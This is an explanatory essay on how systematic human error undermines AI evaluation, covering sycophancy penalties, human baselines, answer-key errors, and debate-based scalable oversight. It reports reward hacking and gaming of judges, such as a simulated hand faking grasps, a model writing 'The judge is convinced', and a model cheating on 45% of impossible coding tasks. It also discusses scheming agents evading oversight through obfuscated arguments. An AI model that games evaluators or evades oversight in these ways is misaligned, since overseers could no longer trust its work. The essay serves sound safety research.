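In the charming-answers example, with β = 1, the ratio is about 2.3 and the penalty about 0.85. With this penalty, training leaves sycophantic answers exactly as common as in the original model. The remaining rewards still have their usual effect within each group, so the model can improve its style or clarity. Of all the changes that would prevent an increase in sycophancy, this penalty keeps the model closest to what RLHF would otherwise produce.

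To apply the penalty, the developer has to recognise both that an answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, and the proof doesn't supply that information. Penalising all agreement would also punish the model for confirming true beliefs. An automatic detector would make mistakes, especially when an answer implies agreement without stating it, and training might then favour answers that exploit those mistakes. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would only keep sycophancy at its level before RLHF.

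### Modelling what the rater believed

Another approach treats a mistaken rating as a correct reaction to what the rater thought had happened. In an experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so people gave it good ratings and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

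*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. If we know the rater believed the hand was holding the ball, the good rating shows the rater values grasping. We can then reward real grasps and give no reward when the hand is only in front of the ball.

They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the ball is undamaged". Each feature has a value to the rater, and two sums use these values:

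- The rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the rater believes the feature is present times its value.
- The true worth of the behaviour is the same sum with how strongly the feature is actually present.

If we know the beliefs, we can work out the values from the ratings and put them into the second sum. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a video, believing that the hand has grasped the ball without damaging it. The grasp and the lack of damage are then worth 10 together, but we can't tell how much each is worth. If the rater gives 4 to another video, believing that the hand has grasped the ball but damaged it, the grasp is worth 4 and the lack of damage 6. A video in which the hand only hides an undamaged ball should then count as 6, even if the rater gave it 10.

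Lang and Forré prove that ratings settle all the values that matter if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believed in while rating. If raters always believe that two features occur together, but the features can occur separately, some ambiguity about the values remains. Adding raters with the same beliefs wouldn't resolve it, but showing raters different videos might.

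This approach can turn a systematic error into useful information, but only if someone knows what the rater believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent everything the exact one could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well this would work with real raters.

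The method also needs the actual features of the behaviour. A simulation records where the ball is. When an answer is persuasive but wrong, we can easily guess that the rater believed it was correct, but someone or something still has to find out that it wasn't. And the method assumes that the rater's values are sound, so it can't help with raters who see exactly what happened and approve of the wrong thing.

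### When the model of the rater is wrong

A developer who misjudges the raters' bias may do more harm by correcting for it than by leaving the ratings alone. If raters overrate confident answers by 0.5 and the developer subtracts 1.5, the reward model will underrate them by 1.0, twice the original error.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly with demonstrations, where a program uses people's actions to infer what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people who were irrational in various ways. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes the person is nearly rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. Wrong assumptions like this reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than the kind of irrationality did. When the program correctly modeled the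 person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes even helped it infer the rewards.

Developers can't expect to know this exactly for real people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that the most common assumptions, such as that people act optimally or nearly so, are all much simpler than real behaviour. It therefore matters how close an assumption needs to be, and the results are mixed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But their worst cases use biases constructed to make that error as large as possible. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

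When rewards are inferred from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, a small error about how raters choose can become a large error in the reward. If raters prefer A to B 99% of the time, A's inferred reward lead is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. A mistake of less than one percentage point can therefore change the lead by 2.3. Near an even split, the same mistake would change it by less than 0.04.

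Shapira and colleagues prove that, in comparisons between sycophantic answers and corrections, errors in the predicted choices can change the average lead only up to a limit proportional to the average error. If raters prefer each answer at least 10% of the time, an average error of two percentage points changes the average lead by at most about 0.2. If the rarer choice can fall to 1%, the limit is about 2. A wrong model of the raters can therefore distort the lead most when they are nearly unanimous, yet a developer who checked only whether raters agree would trust those comparisons most.

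A developer needs some known answers to check any of these corrections, and it matters which answers the developer checks. In the example with 2% persuasive wrong answers, a random sample of 20 answers would have only a 33% chance of including one. If the developer instead checked the top-rated of 100 answers to each of 20 questions, about 17 would be wrong. The people who check them need something that the raters lacked, such as time to read the whole passage or a complete set of tests, because otherwise the same answers will probably persuade them too.

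## What does a human baseline mean when the humans are systematically wrong?

Developers often use a human baseline to show how good a model is. If the people who set the baseline are systematically wrong, a model can beat them by guessing. A model can also lose marks for correct answers if people wrote the answer key.

### Seventeen ways to beat the same people

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 automatic detectors on 10,000 short videos, about 70% of them generated or altered by AI. For comparison, 225 volunteers labelled 22 of the clips, 12 of them fake and 10 real. They caught 44.5% of the fakes and accepted 66.9% of the real clips as real.

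The judges identified fewer than half of the fakes, but they called real clips fake even less often (33.1%). Their d′ was therefore about +0.3, so they could tell fakes from real clips slightly, though they leaned towards answering "real".

Six of the detectors caught a larger share of the fakes than people did, and 11 others accepted a larger share of the real clips. A developer could therefore describe 17 of the 18 as better than people by quoting only the favorable figure, although none did better on both measures. The table shows four of these 17. Its d′ values are approximate, especially where a share is close to 0% or 100%.

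| Judge | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.5% | 66.9% | +0.3 |
| FIRE | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MM-Det | 95.6% | 2.5% | −0.3 |
| D3 | 73.9% | 56.1% | +0.8 |
| GenD | 1.6% | 99.0% | +0.2 |

FIRE labels every video fake, so it is right about 70% of the time on the full collection, where about 70% of the videos are fake. People were right 54.7% of the time on 22 clips, of which 55% were fake. If they had the same error rates on real and fake videos in the full collection, their accuracy would fall to about 51%, even though they would be no worse at telling the two apart.

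Liu and colleagues avoid plain accuracy for this reason. They prefer measures such as macro F1, which scores each class based on missed items and false alarms, then averages the two scores. Macro F1 corrects for some of the imbalance between the classes, but it still depends on their mix. People scored 0.545 on their 22 clips, slightly above a detector called VideoFACT, which scored 0.542 on the full collection. With the full collection's mix, people's error rates would give a score of about 0.506, which is below VideoFACT's and close to random guessing.

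The volunteers included 13 AI specialists, who caught 33% of the fakes, compared with 45% for the 212 undergraduates. But the specialists also accepted about 75% of the real clips, compared with 66% for the undergraduates. The two groups had similar d′, about +0.2 for the specialists and +0.3 for the undergraduates, so the main difference was that the specialists were more reluctant to say "fake".

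### A much higher baseline

People did far better in *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which ten people judged ASMR videos, close-up recordings of things like tapping, brushing and whispering. Their accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%, depending on the generator, but their F1 score for detecting fakes was lower, at 64 to 74 out of 100.

These two sets of figures can't come from the same test if it had equal numbers of real and fake videos, because an accuracy of 91% would then mean an F1 of at least 90. The figures are consistent with people accepting 33 of 40 real videos as real and catching eight, nine or ten out of ten fakes from each generator, if the accuracy gives both classes equal weight but the F1 uses the raw counts. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, the same error rates would give an F1 of 81 to 92.

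This affects the study's main comparison, in which people scored 70 and the best model scored about 45. The models were tested on equal numbers of real and fake videos. On the same mix, the human average would be about 88, so people were probably further ahead than reported.

One comparison in the same study favoured a model. GPT-5 was right about 95% of the time on a set with videos from Sora 2, compared with 91% for people. But GPT-5 was relying on the visible watermark that Sora 2 puts on its videos, and its accuracy fell to about 53% when the researchers removed the watermark.

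Based on the reconstructed counts, people had a d′ of about +1.8 for the hardest generator in the ASMR study, six times that of the volunteers in Liu and colleagues' study. The two studies used very different materials. Liu and colleagues simulated reposting their clips on social media, which blurs fine detail, and cropped some of them because generated videos often have flaws near the edges. Wang and colleagues included sound where they had it. So there is no single human baseline for spotting fake videos, and a model's advantage over people on one collection of videos may not carry over to another.

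### When guessing counts as superhuman

Suppose a developer tests a model on faces like those in Miller and colleagues' study, where people were correct about 43% of the time. Tossing a coin for each face would average 50%, and on a test of 100 faces it would score higher than 43 about nine times out of ten.

A model that scored 55% would beat chance and score 12 points higher than people. But reversing people's answers would give 57%, so their judgments contain slightly more information about the faces than the model's do. The model would score higher because people tend to interpret what they see backwards, which practice with labelled examples might correct.

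A baseline below chance also breaks a common way of scaling scores, in which 0 stands for guessing and 1 for human performance:

(model's score − chance) / (human score − chance)

When people score 43% and chance is 50%, the denominator of the normalized score (human accuracy minus chance) is negative. A model with 60% accuracy then gets −1.4 and a model with 40% accuracy gets +1.4, so ranking models by the normalized score puts them in the wrong order.

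The baseline also depends on whose score the developer uses. In Gray and colleagues' forced-choice test, untrained people recruited online scored 42%, untrained super-recognisers 54% and trained super-recognisers 64%. A model that scored 60% on those faces would be above "human level" if the baseline were either untrained group, but below it if the baseline were the trained super-recognisers.

### What to report

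Many benchmark papers describe their human baselines in too little detail for readers to make these distinctions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 of those gave a number, but only one stated how long people had to answer. Time can matter a lot, as Kamali and colleagues found with generated images.

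*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, covers much of what is missing. It asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, the report has to explain why.

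These rules would have exposed the different mixes of real and fake videos in the two studies above. But a report could follow all of them and still give only a single accuracy figure, which might not show that people were systematically wrong. For a test with two classes, a developer should also report d′ and the error rate for each class, for both people and the model.

A comparison between a model and people could favour either one, depending on the model's prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. LLaMA-3.3-70B identified 5% of the weak proposals and 100% of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 56% of the weak proposals and 74% of the sound ones.

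The report should also say what guessing would score, which is not always 50%. Four of Liu and colleagues' clips were in a category called extended video, in which AI continues real footage. Three were fake and one was real. The undergraduates were right 39.6% of the time, which Liu and colleagues describe as below chance. But they called the fakes "fake" about 29% of the time, and the real clip about as often. Someone who said "fake" at random 29% of the time would get the same 39.6%. The undergraduates scored below 50% because they rarely said "fake" when most of the clips were fake, not because they mistook signs of fakery for signs that a clip was real.

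In a second category, real clips with camera effects such as a hunting autofocus outnumbered fakes by three to one. The undergraduates called about 36% of the real clips and 33% of the fakes fake. Their accuracy was still 56.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing, because most clips were real and they called most clips real. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell real clips from fakes, was close to zero in both categories.

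Results for each item are also useful, because readers can overlook how few items a study used when it had many judges. The 225 volunteers gave nearly 5,000 answers, but they saw only 12 fakes. If the share of people who catch a fake has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across clips, the average over 12 clips has a standard error of about six points, however many people watch them. Results for each clip would also show whether people were mildly unsure about all the fakes or nearly always wrong about a few.

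### When people write the answer key

A test with real and fake videos has a reliable answer key, because the researchers know where each video came from. In tests of expert knowledge, the key usually comes from experts. If they get an answer wrong, a model that gets it right loses a mark.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their answers from theoretical physicists. The best AI agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but follow-up with the physicists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, the agent's answer was right in every one of these cases.

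Errors in an answer key can affect a large share of a test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. The first round of grading rejected 98 answers. The audit traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Excluding the 86 faulty questions raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%.

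If each of those 86 errors causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, someone who answered every problem correctly would score 57% on the original test. A higher score would require matching some of the mistakes in the answer key.

Both checks began with answers that disagreed with the key, so they could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct. The corrections can therefore only raise a model's score. In the audit, 104 answers matched the key, and some might have matched an error in it. This is unlikely when the answer is a long number, unless the model and the expert made the same mistake, perhaps by using the same faulty formula. When a question has only two possible answers, a wrong answer always matches a wrong key.

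A developer could check for this by asking experts to solve a random sample of the questions again, including some where the model agreed with the key. If they found no errors in 50 matching answers, the error rate among all matching answers would probably be below 6%. The experts should work without seeing the original solution, because it might lead them to the same mistake.

### Scoring a model by agreement with experts

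Some questions have no solution that an expert can correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Each of the 92 questions shows a model two proposals and asks which is better. The label, which is treated as the correct answer, is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

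To build the test, Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. A comparison entered the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label, and one person supplied about 40% of the labels.

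The 77% is the rate at which scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair pointed the same way. It measures agreement, not how often researchers pick the better proposal. Suppose each researcher picks the better one with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This equals 77% when *q* is about 87%, in which case a model that always picked the better proposal would match 87% of the labels. But it also equals 77% when *q* is about 13%, which means researchers prefer the worse proposal about 87% of the time. The same model would then match only 13% of the labels.

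Experienced researchers are very unlikely to be that wrong about everything. They could more easily share a blind spot, such as too much faith in a popular technique. They would then agree on the wrong answer for the affected pairs, and a model that gave the right answers would score below chance against their judgments on those pairs.

Baig and colleagues' method is good at removing noise. Agreement with outside researchers was 53% for the initial preferences and 68% for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. Recordings of the discussions show that talking helped because in 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. But two researchers who share a mistaken belief won't disagree about it, so discussion won't correct it. Selecting confident answers won't help either if confidence follows the majority, as it did in Koriat's experiments. It may even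 favour pairs on which researchers share a mistake.

### A score below chance

Most of the models Baig and colleagues tested scored close to 50%, and the lowest scored about 41%. If a newer model scored lower still, the cause could be bad luck, a tendency to pick the wrong proposals, or incorrect labels.

Luck has a lot of room in a test this small. For someone who guesses on 92 independent pairs, the standard error is

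√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result is at the top edge of this range, and the 41% is just inside the bottom. To score below chance by the usual standard, a model would have to get 36 pairs (39%) or fewer right. A guesser does that a little over 2% of the time. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring that low would have been more than one in three.

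The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. A model that badly misjudges one of those could lose more than a tenth of its marks. If this overlap makes the test only as informative as 50 independent pairs, scores from guessing would range from 36% to 64%.

The human figure is also uncertain because Baig and colleagues could measure it on only 85 of the pairs, which gives a range of about 68% to 86%. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people is probably real, but its size is poorly known.

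A model might also really prefer the wrong proposals. Each proposal answered a prompt, such as a question about how to anticipate new kinds of attack, and the two proposals in a pair sometimes shared one. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often judged by this anyway. When the models couldn't see the prompt, they did 17 points better on the pairs that shared one, though with only 18 such pairs, that is an improvement of about three pairs. If the proposals that answer a prompt most directly tend to be the weaker ones, a model that rewards directness would fall below chance, much as people did when they trusted well-proportioned faces.

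Models also tended to change their preferences when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. Because Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, this moves a score towards 50% and can't explain one below chance.

The third possibility is that the labels are wrong. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Haste mostly adds noise, which pushes a good model's score towards 50%. But haste could push the score below that if it led most researchers to rely on the same rule of thumb.

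### Telling a bad model from a bad key

Testing on new pairs would show whether a low score was luck. A model whose preferences are reversed, or that disagrees with the researchers, should score below 50% again. With 400 independent pairs, nearly all guessers would score between 45% and 55%.

To separate the other two explanations, a developer needs evidence from outside the group that made the labels. *SoundnessBench* scores models against two sets of labels, one derived from a machine-learning conference and the other from experts who saw only the proposals, and also on the proposals where both sources agree. If a model does badly against one set and well against the other, at least one set has a problem. But reviewers and experts in the same field may share a mistake, and keeping only the items they agree on would not remove it.

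A fuller report wouldn't reveal systematic error. Baig and colleagues describe how many researchers they recruited, where they found them, how much experience they had and how long they worked, which is most of what *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for. These details help readers decide how far to trust the labels, but they don't show whether the preferred proposals are better.

The most direct check would be to carry out some of the proposed projects and have people who don't know the labels compare the results. Luck would affect individual projects, but it would be as likely to help the rejected proposals as the preferred ones. If the preferred proposal did better in 17 of 20 pairs, that would be strong evidence for the labels, since chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about once in 800 tries. But the check would take a lot of work. The researchers judged the proposals as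 plans for four-month projects, so testing 20 pairs with no proposal in common would mean carrying out 40 such projects.

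## Can oversight methods cope with judges who are systematically wrong?

Few developers have the resources to carry out 40 research projects to check one set of labels. Scalable oversight methods are meant to take less work, by having AI systems break a hard question into small ones that a person can answer. The overall verdict then depends on those answers, and a capable model may learn which of the small questions people get wrong.

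### Where human judgement enters a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and that training models to win debates makes them more truthful.

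In recursive debates, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras study in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones. Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a 20-step argument that a program is safe. Her opponent, Bob, picks the step he thinks is wrong, and Alice breaks that step into smaller ones. They repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for a person to judge. That person's answer decides the debate, even though they never read the whole argument.

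This makes systematic errors much more harmful than noise. Suppose all 20 of Alice's steps are correct, and judges accept 95% of correct steps. If their mistakes are noise, Bob can't predict them, so he wins 5% of the time whichever step he attacks. Taking the majority of three independent judges would reduce this to less than 1%. But suppose every judge rejects the same 5% of correct steps, and Bob can recognize them. He'll find at least one among Alice's 20 steps about 64% of the time, and adding judges won't stop him from winning with it.

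Irving has described debate as a fast way to evaluate a very large computation. In that computation, people with unlimited time would answer every small question in an argument and combine the answers. Debate is meant to reach the same verdict by asking people only a few of those questions. If people's answers are biased, the full computation may give an unsafe result, and a debate that reproduced it perfectly would give the same result.

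### Early experiments with human judges

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, a test with hard questions about long stories. The debates didn't make judges more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates on similar questions. Human debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it, but the judge saw nothing else of the text. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions.

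Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and again hid the text from the judge. People who read the debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

These experiments show that people can learn facts from a debate. They are weaker evidence about systematic errors, because someone who hasn't read a story has few firm misconceptions about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief.

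Some of the gain in Michael's experiment may also come from seeing two arguments instead of one. A judge in a consultancy evaluates a single argument, while a judge in a debate must choose between two. Someone with no response bias who is right 74% of the time on single arguments has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. The same person would be right about 82% of the time when choosing between two such arguments, which is close to the 84% for debate. To measure what the debaters' exchange adds, researchers can use "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate argument for each answer. Recchia and colleagues report that one group that tried this found it to be their strongest baseline.

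In human trials at OpenAI in 2020, dishonest debaters found ways to win. AISI lists two of these methods, ambiguous language and obfuscated arguments, which have flaws that are very hard to find. Irving thinks most later experiments were too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent such arguments under certain conditions, but AISI's agenda lists testing it with human participants as future work.

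### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In the consultancy experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who always trusted the consultant would have scored 50%. A real assistant usually gives the answer it considers most likely, so trusting it may work much better.

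Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is the harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it. Their own attempts, described earlier, didn't beat it either.

However, accuracy alone may understate the value of debate in this comparison. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and debate leads judges to the right verdict 84% of the time, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

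| Outcome, out of 100 answers | Accept every answer | Follow the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95 | 80 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 95 | 84 |

Someone who only wants the best answer should accept the model's answer. But a developer choosing answers for training might prefer the debate, because it cuts the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones from 5% to about 1%, though it also rejects 15 good answers. The drop assumes judges are right 84% of the time on the model's actual mistakes. If the model is wrong mostly where people share its misconception, the debate could leave most of the wrong answers in place.

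Several experiments from 2026 improve on the older designs but use AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the model choose its own answer and had a critic argue against it. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

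In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on an AI judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the model reply to its critic nearly made up for the lost accuracy. This is encouraging for judges who lack skill, but it is little evidence about judges with firm false beliefs, and AI judges may make different errors from people.

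### Judges who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing people who are systematically wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. The false statements fitted a more general false belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find it plausible that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the participants in each part of the study held the general false belief.

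Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that read a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant argued for each side in turn, so the study did not compare debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges. With so few, a final score of 57.6% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so we can't be sure that the debates brought judges above chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, probably by luck, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores are only nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

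Open consultancy would probably have done much better on these questions. When the researchers asked five other commercial models the same questions without giving them any false belief, the models were right 85% to 93% of the time before seeing any debate. The debater, Opus 4.5, outperforms these models on standard benchmarks. If it knew the answers at least as well, participants could have scored 85% or more by asking it and believing the reply. (Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so some of the answers may be wrong.)

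Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right after these debates than in some of the earlier experiments. In a larger pool of participants, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. This fits Koriat's finding that people tend to be more confident in the answer most people choose, because most judges chose the right answer after the debates.

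The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold the false beliefs. Debates then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told the models both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions. Even so, they show that hearing both sides doesn't necessarily correct a judge who starts out wrong.

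### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Irving proposed a way to protect debate from people's errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the May 2025 post mentioned in the first section. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It then gives the critic some control over their answers:

1. Alice claims that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
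2. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting questions, which may cover at most a fraction ε of them.
3. Whenever the debate puts a question to a person and Bob's rule rejects it, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument still holds up.

If the assumption is true, Bob could choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers. Alice therefore can't win with a false claim that depends on people's mistakes. Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so a true claim needs an argument that holds up under any set of errors of the permitted size. Irving states this result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is less confident about debaters with realistic limits.

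Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. If Alice's argument depends on one answer, Bob can overwrite it and win. But Alice might claim that at least 80% of a program's 100,000 outputs are harmless, with each output a separate question. If people judge 95% of them harmless, Bob can lower that figure only to 85%, so Alice still wins. The method therefore favours claims supported by many separate judgements over claims that depend on a few.

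Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Asking Cliff shows how the rule applies to a question, and he is then reset so he doesn't remember being asked. The developer can ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that he isn't rejecting too much. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, so the sample can be large.

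Cliff has to decide what to reject before knowing how the argument will develop, which could be very difficult. Irving considers building up the rule gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how. People can be asked the same question in different branches of the argument, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance among them.

### Which questions count towards the error rate?

Saying that judges are wrong on at most 1% of questions means little unless we know whether these are the questions people normally encounter or the ones trained debaters end up asking. Irving warns that the two sets may be very different, because debaters could steer towards strange questions that people rarely encounter and often get wrong.

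In an invented example, judges get 1% of ordinary questions wrong overall, but they get 80% wrong in one strange class that makes up 0.5% of those questions. That class adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. But if debaters steer nearly every debate into it, judges will be wrong on about 80% of the questions they receive.

If Bob's allowance is 1% of the questions that arise in debates, he can correct only a few of these errors, and Alice can win with false claims. If the allowance is 1% of ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite the entire strange class, which blocks the false claims but also every true claim that depends on the class.

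The developer can watch the trained debaters to see which questions arise in debates, but may not know how often people would ordinarily encounter each kind of question. In both cases, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε. Many important questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with.

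Even where answers are known, confirming a small ε takes many questions. If people answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would have to answer about 3,000 without a mistake.

Irving replied that a developer could sometimes pay for more accurate answers, for instance from a team with more expertise and time, and compare them with the usual judges' answers. This would reveal mistakes that careful experts avoid, but not those they share with everyone else, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the aether. The measured error rate could therefore be much too low.

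Irving's other suggestion was that the developer raise ε until the AI system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He acknowledged that this "isn't amazing", and the method gives no evidence that people's real error rate is below the chosen figure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a similar gap. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and anyone applying them has to supply both rates.

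Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interference. In his example, the judge is not a human but an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that one particular program stops but can't prove it herself. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can overwrite every answer that would help her. Alice would lose even though her claim is true and the judge itself is never wrong.

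Irving's reply covered how to set ε but not this objection. The objection looks serious for any debate about a specific case, such as whether one piece of code has a security flaw, if ε is measured over all the questions people might be asked. Measuring it only over the questions that arise in debates would limit Bob more tightly, but would bring back the danger that people are wrong about many of them. Wei Dai's example also assumes that Bob picks his rule after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. A rule fixed beforehand would be harder to tailor to the claim, but might miss the judge's mistakes that are relevant to it.

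### Research that people judge badly

Breaking a question down helps if people judge the parts better than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this condition may not hold for research on AI alignment, which some developers hope to automate. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps researchers estimate how likely the next is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

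Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones without clear criteria for success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. But researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement about this is systematically flawed. Splitting the safety assessment into smaller parts still leaves people to judge questions like "How relevant is this experiment to the next agent?"

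They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training for human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it did for reward models. Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name lets the tested model recognize the test. They can produce more work than people have time to check, and they may come to use arguments that people can't follow.

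Some of the paper's evidence concerns errors that people did catch. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The researchers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the cheating easy to recognise. This shows that models produce misleading work. The paper doesn't provide a figure for how often reviewers would miss such work in real research, though its argument depends most on that figure.

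Errors can also accumulate even when each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming but all share an assumption that could be false. Agents with the same weights and training data, checked by reviewers with the same biases, could easily produce such papers.

For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and a harmless agent always passes every test. If the shared assumption is true, a scheming agent has a one in three chance of passing each paper's test. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude, after ten passes, that the chance of scheming is about one in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. The chance of scheming is then about one in 11. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would hardly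 lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues say debate doesn't solve this problem because it breaks a claim into a logical argument whose steps are either right or wrong. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, and a judge who gets each probability right could still combine them wrongly.

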